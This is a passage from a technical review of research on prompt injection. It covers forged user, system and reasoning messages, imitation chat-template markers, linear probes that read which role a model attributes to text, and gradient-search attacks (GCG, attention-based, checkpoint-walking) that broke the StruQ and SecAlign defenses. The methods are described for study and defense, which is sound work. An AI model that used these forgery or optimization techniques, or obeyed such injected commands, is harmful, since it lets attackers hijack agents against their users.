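| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio can exceed 100% because its numerator and denominator come from separate runs. The forged successes need not be a subset of the genuine ones, and chance alone can make the forged rate higher. For Opus 5 the gap is 1.1 points. Edelman and colleagues say that a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error, and they doubt that the model really obeys forgeries more than it obeys users. The two conditions also differ in conversation history as well as channel. In the genuine condition, the user makes the malicious request after the first task is done. The forgery adds an invented history in which the assistant has already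 replied and the user then asks it to repeat the first tool call and carry out the malicious task.

Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table but carried out fewer forged tasks than Sonnet 5, whose ratio is much lower, because Opus 5 refused more tasks regardless of who asked. The model with the highest ratio is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous to deploy. The ratio is the better measure of authority discrimination, but an operator who wants to know how often an attack will do damage needs the middle column.

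The ratio also depends on formatting details of the test. By default, AgentDojo converts tool output to YAML, a data format, and alters certain characters. Edelman and colleagues skipped this step for these six results. In the default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but failed on Opus 5. Testing only in that format would have made Opus 5 look robust, but the attack also worked on it with JSON output and with line breaks and quotation marks in the attack escaped, with a ratio of 83.6% (95% interval 75.6% to 91.8%).

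Models often refuse AgentDojo's malicious tasks because many of them are suspicious in themselves. Edelman and colleagues therefore also built a set of 24 everyday tasks, such as editing a document or changing a thermostat, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's from it. Every task ends in a specific tool call, so doing nothing never counts as correct. The forgeries succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant model. On AgentDojo, by contrast, Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the highest. One set of tasks therefore isn't enough to establish how well a model resists forged user messages, even when the attack method is the same.

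### Style and structure as separate cues

These forgeries imitated both the structure of a new message, with markers and a role name, and the way a user writes. Edelman and colleagues separated the two with a test called "Who Said What". They gave a model a finished conversation and asked whether the message containing a short snippet, which appeared only once in the conversation, was a tool result. They scored the answer from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

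In the version with misleading content, Edelman and colleagues merged consecutive messages into one, so that a user's words might appear in the middle of a tool result with no markers around them. In the version with misleading structure, they filled every message with random web text, so that style gave no clue to the sender, and put imitation markers around part of the text. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by markers. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results changed with the wording of the question, and that a model may rely on different cues in other settings. The test measures how a model answers questions about a message, which may differ from how it acts on the message.

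To study why a model that had learned to resist one kind of imitation might still be fooled by another, Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer transformer in three stages that mimic the training of a real model. The messages were random tokens, with different token frequencies for users and tools, and the correct continuation depended on whether the last message came from a user or a tool. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations had no role markers and 10% had informal markers made of ordinary tokens. In the second stage, every message had real control tokens. The third stage added attacks based on content. In half of the conversations, some messages had the token frequencies of the wrong role, and the model had to respond according to the real role.

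After the second stage, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake markers, but content in the wrong style fooled it. After the third stage, it resisted that content but followed the fake markers. Forgeries that combined fake markers with content in the wrong style worked after both stages.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Edelman and colleagues describe a two-layer network that finds the last speaker by giving each earlier position $j$ a score,

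$$\text{score}_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + r_j + \eta f_j),$$

and reading the role at the position with the highest score. Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", and $r_j$ and $f_j$ are close to 1 if a real or a fake start marker comes just before it. The term $\kappa j$ favors recent positions, $\beta$ is a large constant, and $\eta$ sets how much a fake marker counts. With $\eta = 0$ the network always finds the true sender. With $\eta = 1$ it accepts whichever role was announced last, real or fake.

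If the training conversations contain no fake markers, $f_j$ is zero everywhere and $\eta$ has no effect on any prediction, so training does not favor the safe value. The first stage of the toy experiment even made informal markers useful, and the two later stages contained none. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training leads to this particular network, but the argument applies to any rule that differs from the correct one only on forgeries missing from the training data.

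They checked the idea on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, using the attribution question from "Who Said What". One copy got extra training against misleading content and another against fake markers. The forgeries used in the final test did not appear in either copy's training. The table gives the share of correct answers about the sender:

| Test | Original model | Trained against content | Trained against fake markers |
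|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own style | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other styles | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle new examples of the kind it had trained on, but learned little or nothing about the other kind. Developers commonly test a model on examples held back from the training set, and both copies would have scored 100% on such a test. A test can expose this weakness only if it includes a kind of forgery that was absent from training.

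### Whether the real role has any effect

A model could also pass a forgery test without using roles at all. To check for this, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, used a system message that told an assistant to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They put the same sentence, telling the assistant to drop these restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. They compared GPT-3.5 with a copy they had trained on data modeled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy.

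When the user canceled the restrictions, the original model refused 100% of the time and the trained one 99.8%. When the system message canceled them, the original refused 74% of the time and the trained one 99.2%. Some refusals are understandable in the second case, since the system message contradicts itself. But the extra training nearly removed the difference in refusal rates between the two channels. The trained model had apparently learned to refuse whenever the override sentence appeared, which would have looked like robustness in a test that used only forgeries.

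Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to treat user messages as data, using only harmless examples so that it could not memorize attacks. The trained model withstood 90% of one set of password-game attacks but only 33% of the hijacking attacks from Tensor Trust. One reason was that it had learned to recognize the kinds of task that appeared in system messages during training, such as grammar checks, and followed them wherever they occurred. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training raised the Tensor Trust figure to 72%.

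The improved model had a different shortcut, which was to give special weight to whatever came first in the conversation. In a case study with one attack template, it resisted every attack when the key instruction opened the system message, but fewer than half when general remarks about being a helpful assistant came before that instruction. Inserting blank filler, or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training with a large gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. A fixed set in which every system message begins with the key instruction would not reveal this weakness, no matter how varied its forgeries were.

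Models can respond to words that claim authority as well as to where an instruction appears. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as all capitals and all lower case. When one rule was in the system message and the other in the user's message, GPT-4o mini followed only the system's rule 42.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 10.1% of the time. They then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to people or groups of different standing. GPT-4o mini followed a chief executive's rule over an intern's 56.2% of the time, and a rule backed by most experts over a minority view 61.5% of the time. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 34.2% and 47.0%.

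Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more to familiar social ranks than to the system role, but the evidence for deference is weaker than this conclusion implies. A model that ignored status and followed one of the two rules at random would score 50%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored below that in every social condition. In one case the order of the rules had a large effect, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet following the majority's rule 75.6% of the time in one order and 30.8% in the other. The low scores in the first condition are better evidence, and they show that the system role had little force in these 2024 models. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the rules move from two messages into one and their wording changes.

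Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording fixed and varied the other features separately. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. In one experiment, they put an operator's policy in either the real system message or a user message, with the same text and the same label naming the operator in both. The user-message version is a forged operator message with a plain-text label, except that its instructions are harmless. The experiment therefore compares a genuine message with an exact copy in the wrong channel.

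When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the policy came first, models in all 26 configurations followed the copy over a later conflicting instruction more often than they followed the genuine message, by 6 to 49 points. The role may not be the cause, because the chat templates put tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the policy also changes its position relative to them. The effect was absent in formatting tasks that offered no tools. The genuine role did help in the other kinds of task on the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages. When the policy came last, these models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a real developer message and in 54% to 63% if it was labeled user text.

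The order of the instructions often had more effect than the role. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the same instructions were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 of the 26 configurations models followed the later instruction more often. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation in at most 17% of its conflicts with later instructions, none of which claimed any special authority. These models would therefore often obey a request placed late in the conversation, with or without a forged system message.

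## Measurements of whom the model takes to be speaking

The evidence so far on whether a model mistakes the sender of a forged message has come from its behavior and its answers to questions. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while reading and check, before it writes anything, whether it takes a passage to be from the user or from a tool.

### What a linear probe measures

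As a transformer reads a conversation, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. The activation depends on the token and on everything before it, so it may contain information about who is speaking. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract one such piece of information. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. A probe for roles has one set of weights per role and converts the sums into probabilities:

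$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_r$ holds the weights for role $r$, and $b_r$ is a constant. The language model doesn't change. Because the probe is simple, a successful one shows that the information was already present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

A role probe trained on ordinary conversations could succeed by recognizing style alone, because text inside user tags (the control tokens and role name that the chat template puts around a user's message) also sounds like a user. To avoid this problem, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. Because the words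 were the same under all five labels, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the effect of the tags. They left the tags' own activations out of the training data and added filler so that the passages sat at similar positions in every version. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

### Text that keeps the role it sounds like

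Ye and colleagues first applied a probe to one conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. In the user-tagged version, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of being a user's.

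A single conversation is thin evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations on each of four open-weight models. This time they put the users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when an attacker hides a request in a web page. The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to the user role:

| Model | In user tags | In tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
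| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. That is stronger than the data allow. The tags did lower every figure in the table, and the probes could not have learned anything from neutral web text if tags left no trace. What the results show is that style outweighs the tag in the direction the probe reads. Suppose an activation is the sum of a neutral part $h_0$, a shift $t\,u$ caused by the tag and a shift $s\,v$ caused by style. A probe with weights $w$ then computes

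$$w \cdot h = w \cdot h_0 + t\,(w \cdot u) + s\,(w \cdot v).$$

If the style term is larger, the reading follows style. But the activation still contains the tag's contribution, which weights at right angles to $v$ could recover, and later layers of the model might too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tag and style share a feature only as far as their linear projections overlap.

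Position affected scores for the system role much as style did. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a genuine system message 100 tokens from the start. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% for the system role, while the genuine system message scored about 5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a trained model gave special weight to whatever came first. A low system-role score is therefore not enough to expose a fake system message, because a real one in the same place could also score low.

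### Does the reading predict obedience?

To test whether these readings matter for behavior, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgery imitated the way the target model reasons and concluded that the request was allowed. Reasoning has no rank in the instruction hierarchy, but a model normally acts on its own conclusions, and the forgery exploits this. Six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests without the forgery and with about 60% on average when it was added. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

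Another language model then reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target's characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single common two-word phrase lowered it to 42%. The probe's average reading for the reasoning role also fell, from 79% for the original forgeries to 29% for the reworded ones. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%.

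When the researchers pooled the 626 original and reworded attacks on gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by this reading, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. Much of that rise may reflect the difference between the original and reworded versions, because the model had complied with more than 80% of the original forgeries, and those are also the ones with high readings.

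A second experiment, on attacks against an agent, is better controlled. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command, to send a file of secrets to an outside server, in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarize. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 wrappers. Some stated that the user was speaking, some imitated other models' chat templates, and some gave no hint of a role. They took the probe's reading only on the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the model sent the file in 2% of cases where the command looked least like a user's by the probe's measure, and in 70% where it looked most like one.

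The reading also carried information beyond what the wrapper declared. A logistic regression gave

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $U$ is the probe's probability for the user role, and the $D$ terms are 1 if the wrapper declares that role and 0 if not. For a wrapper that declares the user, the formula puts the chance of success at about 33% when $U$ is 0.1 and about 62% when $U$ is 0.3.

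The reading came first, so success could not have caused it, but a third factor could have influenced both. For example, a wrapper that makes the web page appear to end might raise the reading and separately make the command look like the next thing to do. Ye and colleagues changed the text in these experiments but did not change the activations directly. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the activation toward or away from the user role, and check whether the model follows the command more or less often.

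### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

These results are meant to explain why models do well on benchmarks but badly against people who keep trying. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model can resist a command in a web page. In role perception, the model identifies the page as tool output and ignores any command in it, however worded. In attack memorization, the model recognizes a kind of request that it learned in training to treat as an attack, such as one to upload a file of passwords. Only role perception should work on new attacks. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models rely on memorization.

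The experiments support the claim that role perception is unreliable, at least in the models probed, but they don't establish that memorization explains the remaining resistance. Ye and colleagues did not compare familiar attacks with equally harmful unfamiliar ones or examine the models' training data. They infer memorization by ruling out reliable role perception, but other explanations are possible. A model may refuse a task no matter who requests it, as Claude Opus 5 often did when the real user asked. It may also refuse to upload a file because doing so is unrelated to summarizing a page.

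The agent experiment is some evidence that memorization is not the whole explanation. The command was identical in every wrapper, so a model that resisted only by recognizing the command should have resisted about equally in all of them. Memorization of suspicious wrappers also seems an unlikely explanation, because imitations of other models' chat templates are a known type of attack, yet several were among the wrappers with the highest readings for the user role, where attacks tended to succeed. A simpler explanation is that gpt-oss-20b acts on its estimate of who is speaking, and that an attacker can change that estimate. The model resisted 98% of the attacks in the group where the command looked least like a user's.

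### Which instruction will win

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for an internal sign of which side a model will take when the system and the user disagree. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English, and put one in the system message and the other in the user's. All the labels were true, so no message was forged. As a control, they also put both instructions in a single user message. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system's instruction in only 10% of conflicts, less often than it followed the first instruction in the control.

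They then trained probes that used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction Llama would follow. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of its accuracy on each outcome, so that guessing scores 50%). Without the activations, a classifier given only the pair of instructions, how each was phrased and which one was the system's reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were 20 and 16 points.

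Balp-Straffon and colleagues also changed the activations, which the role confusion study did not do. On four of the conflicts, they added a vector at one layer while Llama wrote its answer, and the share of coherent answers that followed the system rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vector was an average of four probes' directions, one from each conflict. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised the share only to 15.6% and produced refusals and repetition. Three standard ways of training a probe found directions that were far from parallel to one another, although all three separated the outcomes well.

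A direction that predicts obedience very accurately may have almost no influence on it, so the rise from 2% to 70% in the role-probe results does not by itself establish that the measured confusion causes the obedience. The steering result comes from only one model and four conflicts about format and wording, and the vector had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of those conflicts.

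### Comparing the reading with the true role

The serving software records the true role of every message, so a probe's mistakes can reveal forgeries. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that flags a message as a forgery if it came from a tool but the probe classifies part of it as coming from a user or the assistant.

Their probe differs from Ye and colleagues' mainly in its training data. It was trained on whole conversations in the model's real chat template, with every message filled with random tokens so that the content gave no clue to the sender. It uses the activations of all layers together to estimate whether each token belongs to a tool message. A message's score is that of its most suspicious token, so an attacker cannot hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text.

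The researchers tested the detector on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using several kinds of forgery, from pure imitation of style to full imitation of the chat template. They counted only forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. Their results cover false positive rates (the share of harmless messages flagged) from 0% to 1%, because an agent reads so many tool outputs that a higher rate would be impractical. On both models, the detector caught more than 99% of the forgeries without flagging any harmless message. It outperformed probes trained directly on examples of injections, as well as the best of more than a hundred probes based on the method of Ye and colleagues. If those probes classify text in a user's style as user text even inside tool output, they may flag ordinary emails.

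The test included 2,156 harmless runs and conversations, so even if they were independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.14%. For the 128 harmless AgentDojo runs alone, it could be as high as 2.3%. The curve's threshold was also chosen using the same harmless examples used to measure the false positive rate. In a further test with a threshold fixed beforehand, the probe flagged none of 1,000 harmless conversations and all of 1,000 forgeries on each model.

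Asking the model who had sent a passage also exposed forgeries at first. Once attackers anticipated the question and planted an answer to it, asking caught almost none of the forgeries on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, while the probe still caught every modified forgery.

An outside test found a much weaker signal, although in a different setting. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probe of Ye and colleagues to measure how closely untrusted text resembled a system message. They tested general prompt injections, many of which did not imitate a role. They report the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, which is 50% for a useless detector. On Qwen3.6-35B, this was 82% for attacks that succeeded and 63% for those that failed. On Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 80% and 76%. The probe responded more strongly to successful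 attacks, but it distinguished attacks from harmless text far too poorly to serve as an alarm. Edelman and colleagues say their own detector cannot catch injections that do not impersonate anyone.

### An attacker who knows about the probe

The forgeries with a planted answer were adapted to the question but not to the probe. Edelman and colleagues left some types of forgery out of their comparison detectors' training, but none of their attackers saw the probe's scores or tried to lower them. Gupta and Tembey revised some attacks after seeing how the model responded, but they also hid the detector's scores from the attacker, and they list attacks adapted to detectors as future work. No published experiment appears to have optimized a forgery against a role probe, so the 99% is a score on a fixed set of forgeries, however varied.

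An attacker with access to the model's weights would look for a message that makes the model carry out the request while keeping the probe's reading at "tool". Results for other internal detectors, all on prompt injection in general, don't show clearly whether this would work. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, cut the share of attacks that their own detector caught from 100% to 48% by optimizing the attacks against it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that a detector based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, performed much worse under such attacks. But *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector still missed few attacks, because the changes that made the model obey also made the attack easier to detect.

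Such an attack on a role probe would also test the theory of role confusion. If a model obeys a forged message because of the feature the probe measures, an attacker cannot make the probe label the message "tool" without also making the model stop obeying it. If an attacker does manage this, the probe was measuring something that usually accompanies the mistake but does not cause it.

### What a reading adds to an attack test

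Attack tests record whether the model obeyed. A reading taken in the same run can help explain why:

| | Probe reads the true sender | Probe reads the claimed sender |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys | It probably gave a low-ranking sender too much priority | It probably mistook the sender |
| Model does not obey | It may have recognized the forgery | It probably resisted for another reason, such as the nature of the task |

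The lower right cell is the most useful for evaluating a fixed set. Forgeries in that cell count as successes for the model, although the same disguise might well have worked with a more acceptable request. The entries are only as reliable as the probe, and filling them in requires access to activations, which for commercial models usually only the developer has. Edelman and colleagues note that one such developer, Anthropic, already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

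These measurements can't replace attack tests, because models with similar measurements can behave very differently. In tests by Ye and colleagues, users' messages inside tool tags measured as 85% user in gpt-oss-120b, nearly the same as in gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-120b obeyed at most 2% of the plain commands hidden in web pages, compared with 26% for gpt-oss-20b. When the attackers added forged reasoning to those commands, every model tested obeyed at least 56%.

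## Gradient attacks on models trained to ignore forged instructions

The same weights that researchers use to read whom a model takes to be speaking can help an attacker search for text that makes the model obey. StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses from 2024, reduced the success of hand-written forgeries almost to zero, but in 2025 three research groups broke them much more often with stronger searches. Only some of these prompt injections imitate a higher authority.

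### Reserved delimiters and two ways of training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits each query into a prompt, which the application's developer writes, and data, which may come from anyone. The software marks the start of each part with delimiters made of reserved tokens. Before inserting the data, it deletes any text that spells out a delimiter, and it repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one delimiter can join the characters around it into another. An attacker who controls only the data therefore cannot produce a genuine delimiter.

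The model still has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them on ordinary examples, altering up to half of them. In some, they added a second instruction at the end of the data. In others, they also put fake delimiters and a fake response before that instruction, as if the first task were finished. The correct answer always responded only to the developer's prompt.

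Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a follow-up with the same lead author, kept the delimiters but changed the training. They argued that StruQ teaches a model which answer is right without showing it which answer is wrong. A model can give so many different replies that making one of them more likely does little to suppress another. SecAlign therefore uses preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies to the same input: a good one that answers the developer, and a bad one that answers the injection. Training minimizes

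$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (g - b)}\right),$$

where $g$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the good reply compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, $b$ is the same change for the bad reply, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the bad reply was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

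### Hand-written forgeries almost never worked

The main tests of both defenses used 208 prompts and nearly always the same harmless injected request, to print the word "Hacked". The attacks differed in the text around the request. Some added nothing, and others added a command to ignore earlier instructions. *Completion attacks* added text that imitates a finished response, followed by what looks like a new prompt from the developer. These attacks forge authority because they present data as the developer's instructions.

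Forged structure made attacks on undefended models succeed much more often. On Llama-7B, the bare request succeeded 6% of the time, a completion attack with unrelated delimiters 29%, and one with the exact delimiters 96%. StruQ reduced all three to 0%, and no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either of its two models. In SecAlign's main test, hand-written attacks succeeded 0% of the time on all five models.

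The 0% success rate for exact copies of the delimiters reflects the software filter, which deletes them before the model sees them. To test the model itself, Chen and colleagues tried nine near-copies, such as delimiters with a spelling mistake or different capitalization. These succeeded 61% to 92% of the time on undefended Llama-7B and at most 1% with StruQ. Although they were the strongest attack tailored to StruQ that its developers could find by hand, they are still target-matched forgeries rather than the work of an adaptive attacker.

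Results were worse when Chen and colleagues ran a hand-written attack on SEP, a broader benchmark with a different injected task in each of its 9,100 examples. Llama-3 8B Instruct with SecAlign obeyed 6.5% of injections at the end of the data, where training had placed them, and 11.0% of those at the start. With StruQ, the model obeyed at most 2.1% in either position, but it had become much less useful. A judge preferred its answers to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

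### How the gradient search works

Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, looks for a string of tokens that makes a model give a chosen reply. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to make models answer harmful questions. In the StruQ and SecAlign tests, the attacker places the injected request in the data and adds a suffix, usually of 20 tokens. The search then minimizes the loss

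$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the target reply, here "Hacked". The loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain to give that reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes, so the attacker cannot try them all. GCG improves one suffix step by step:

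1. It estimates how the loss would change if token $v$ replaced the token at position $i$, using $\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_i}} L$. Here $e_v$ is the model's vector for token $v$, and $\nabla_{e_{x_i}} L$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of small changes to the vector at position $i$. It keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 in all for 20 positions.
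2. It draws 512 of these replacements at random. Each gives a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
3. It runs the model on all 512 new suffixes, calculates the true loss of each and keeps the best.
4. It repeats the process from there until the model gives the target reply or the search reaches its limit, usually 500 steps.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The full search runs the model 256,000 times (500 × 512) for a single prompt, which Chen and colleagues say takes more than half an hour.

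GCG succeeded on 58% of prompts against StruQ on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B. In the later SecAlign tests, its success rate on Llama-7B was 60% against StruQ and 14% against SecAlign. Its rate against SecAlign on the other four models was between 0% and 9%. SecAlign's training included no optimized strings, so the low rates suggested it would also withstand unfamiliar attacks.

### Three stronger tests in 2025

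Three studies in 2025 re-examined that result. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* changed the requests. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, changed the loss that the search minimizes. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, changed where the search starts. All three tested SecAlign on Llama-3 8B Instruct, although not always with the same copy of the defended model. The attackers had the weights and the complete prompt in every test, and the table shows what else they used or changed:

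| Attack | What else the attacker used or changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original test | nothing | 0% |
| GCG, repeated in the audit | the same template for search and test | 6% |
| GCG, repeated in the attention study | nothing, then 15 more tokens | 12.5%, then 45% |
| Attention attack | attention patterns, then 15 more tokens | 20%, then 72.5% |
| GCG on varied requests | two other sets of tasks | 24% and 72% |
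| The same, with imitation delimiters | ordinary tokens resembling the reserved ones | 46% and 88% |
| GCG through checkpoints | copies of the model saved during training | 88% |

An error partly explains why the first two rows differ. Yang and colleagues found that the original code ran the search with one prompt template and tested the resulting suffix with another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. When they repeated the test on 50 prompts, GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B Instruct rose from 1% to 18% against SecAlign and from 15% to 88% against StruQ. They had also retrained the defended models, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

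*A Critical Evaluation* criticizes the StruQ and SecAlign tests for relying on one injected phrase. The criticism is fair for the optimized attacks, but SecAlign's developers had also tried a hand-written attack on the varied tasks in SEP. The new test used two benchmarks that vary both the developer's task and the injected one: Open-Prompt-Injection, which covers seven language tasks such as spam detection, and MMLU-PI, which uses multiple-choice questions. The attacker optimized a string placed before the injected request. GCG takes a lot of computation, so the test used only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second. Each score is the average of how well the model did the attacker's task, which for multiple-choice questions is the share of answers that match the attacker's.

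Some of these matches could be accidental. On MMLU-PI, the attacker's answer is always a wrong answer to the developer's question, so a model that ignores the injection but gets the question wrong may give the attacker's answer by chance. The SecAlign model answered only 34% of the clean questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would match the attacker about 22% of the time without obeying the injection. The 14% that a hand-written attack scored on this benchmark is therefore no evidence of obedience. GCG's 72% is far too high to explain this way, but a single letter that the model might have chosen anyway is also an easier target than the word "Hacked". That may explain the higher rate as much as the variety of requests does.

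*The model's attention.* A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens as the model produces the next one. The weights add up to 1 and indicate how much the head draws on each token. Pandya and colleagues reasoned that a model would follow the injected request if it paid attention to nothing else, and they minimized

$$\sum_{h} w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_h[n, j]\Big).$$

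$A_h[n,j]$ is head $h$'s attention from the last position $n$ to token $j$, and $J$ contains the tokens of the injected request. The inner sum reaches 1 when a head attends only to the request, so the loss is then zero. The weight $w_h$ measures how sensitive the probability of the target reply is to changes in that head's attention. Pandya and colleagues set it to zero for the least sensitive three quarters of the heads. They first minimized this loss, then started ordinary GCG from the result, using 500 steps in total.

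On Mistral-7B Instruct with SecAlign, this raised the success rate from 32.5% to 75% with the original budget of 20 tokens. The budget mattered more on Llama-3, where five extra tokens in front of the request raised the success rate of ordinary GCG from 12.5% to 32.5% and that of the attention attack from 20% to 57.5%. These figures come from 40 prompts, because ten of the 50 the researchers drew were too demanding for their hardware. Since an attacker who controls a web page can easily add tokens, Pandya and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate grows with the budget.

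StruQ was weaker. GCG alone broke 28 of the 40 prompts on Mistral and 23 on Llama-3. The attention attack then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3. Together, the two attacks broke 95% of the prompts on Mistral and 77.5% on Llama-3.

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Yang and colleagues first used GCG to find a suffix that worked on the undefended model, which is easy to attack. They then tried that suffix on a slightly more robust checkpoint, changed it until it worked there, and continued through the checkpoints to the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints are so similar that a suffix for one usually needs only a few changes to work on the next. For Llama-3 with SecAlign, they used 102 of the 898 checkpoints, choosing those where training was changing the model most.

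Against SecAlign, this attack succeeded on 88% of prompts for Llama-3, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. Against StruQ, the rates were 100%, 100% and 90%. To check whether extra computing alone could explain the gain, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary GCG against the finished SecAlign models for the same number of steps per prompt. It succeeded on only 12%, 22% and 32% of prompts. The finished models therefore had weaknesses that ordinary GCG failed to find.

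### Attackers who do not have the weights

An 88% success rate in an audit doesn't estimate how often a real attack on a commercial product would succeed. Someone attacking a commercial model such as GPT or Claude has neither its weights nor its training checkpoints. They often don't know the user's prompt either, whereas each suffix in these tests was usually optimized for one exact prompt. Pandya and colleagues themselves say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that a provider could also notice and block someone who sent 256,000 queries.

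Yang and colleagues reply that a defense should be tested against a stronger attacker than it is likely to meet, since nobody can predict how attacks will improve. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. If a model withstands an attacker with full access, weaker attackers should fail too.

However, the result of a gradient attack depends on how well the attack searches. In the original SecAlign test, the attacker had complete access and a success rate of 0%, but that rate was not an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. Yang and colleagues note that more realistic attacks with less access, including some that use reinforcement learning, have since broken these defenses.

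They also relaxed their own assumptions. Anyone can download the original Llama-3 and its defended version, so an attacker can construct substitutes for the missing checkpoints by mixing the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{undefended}} + t\,\theta_{\text{defended}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

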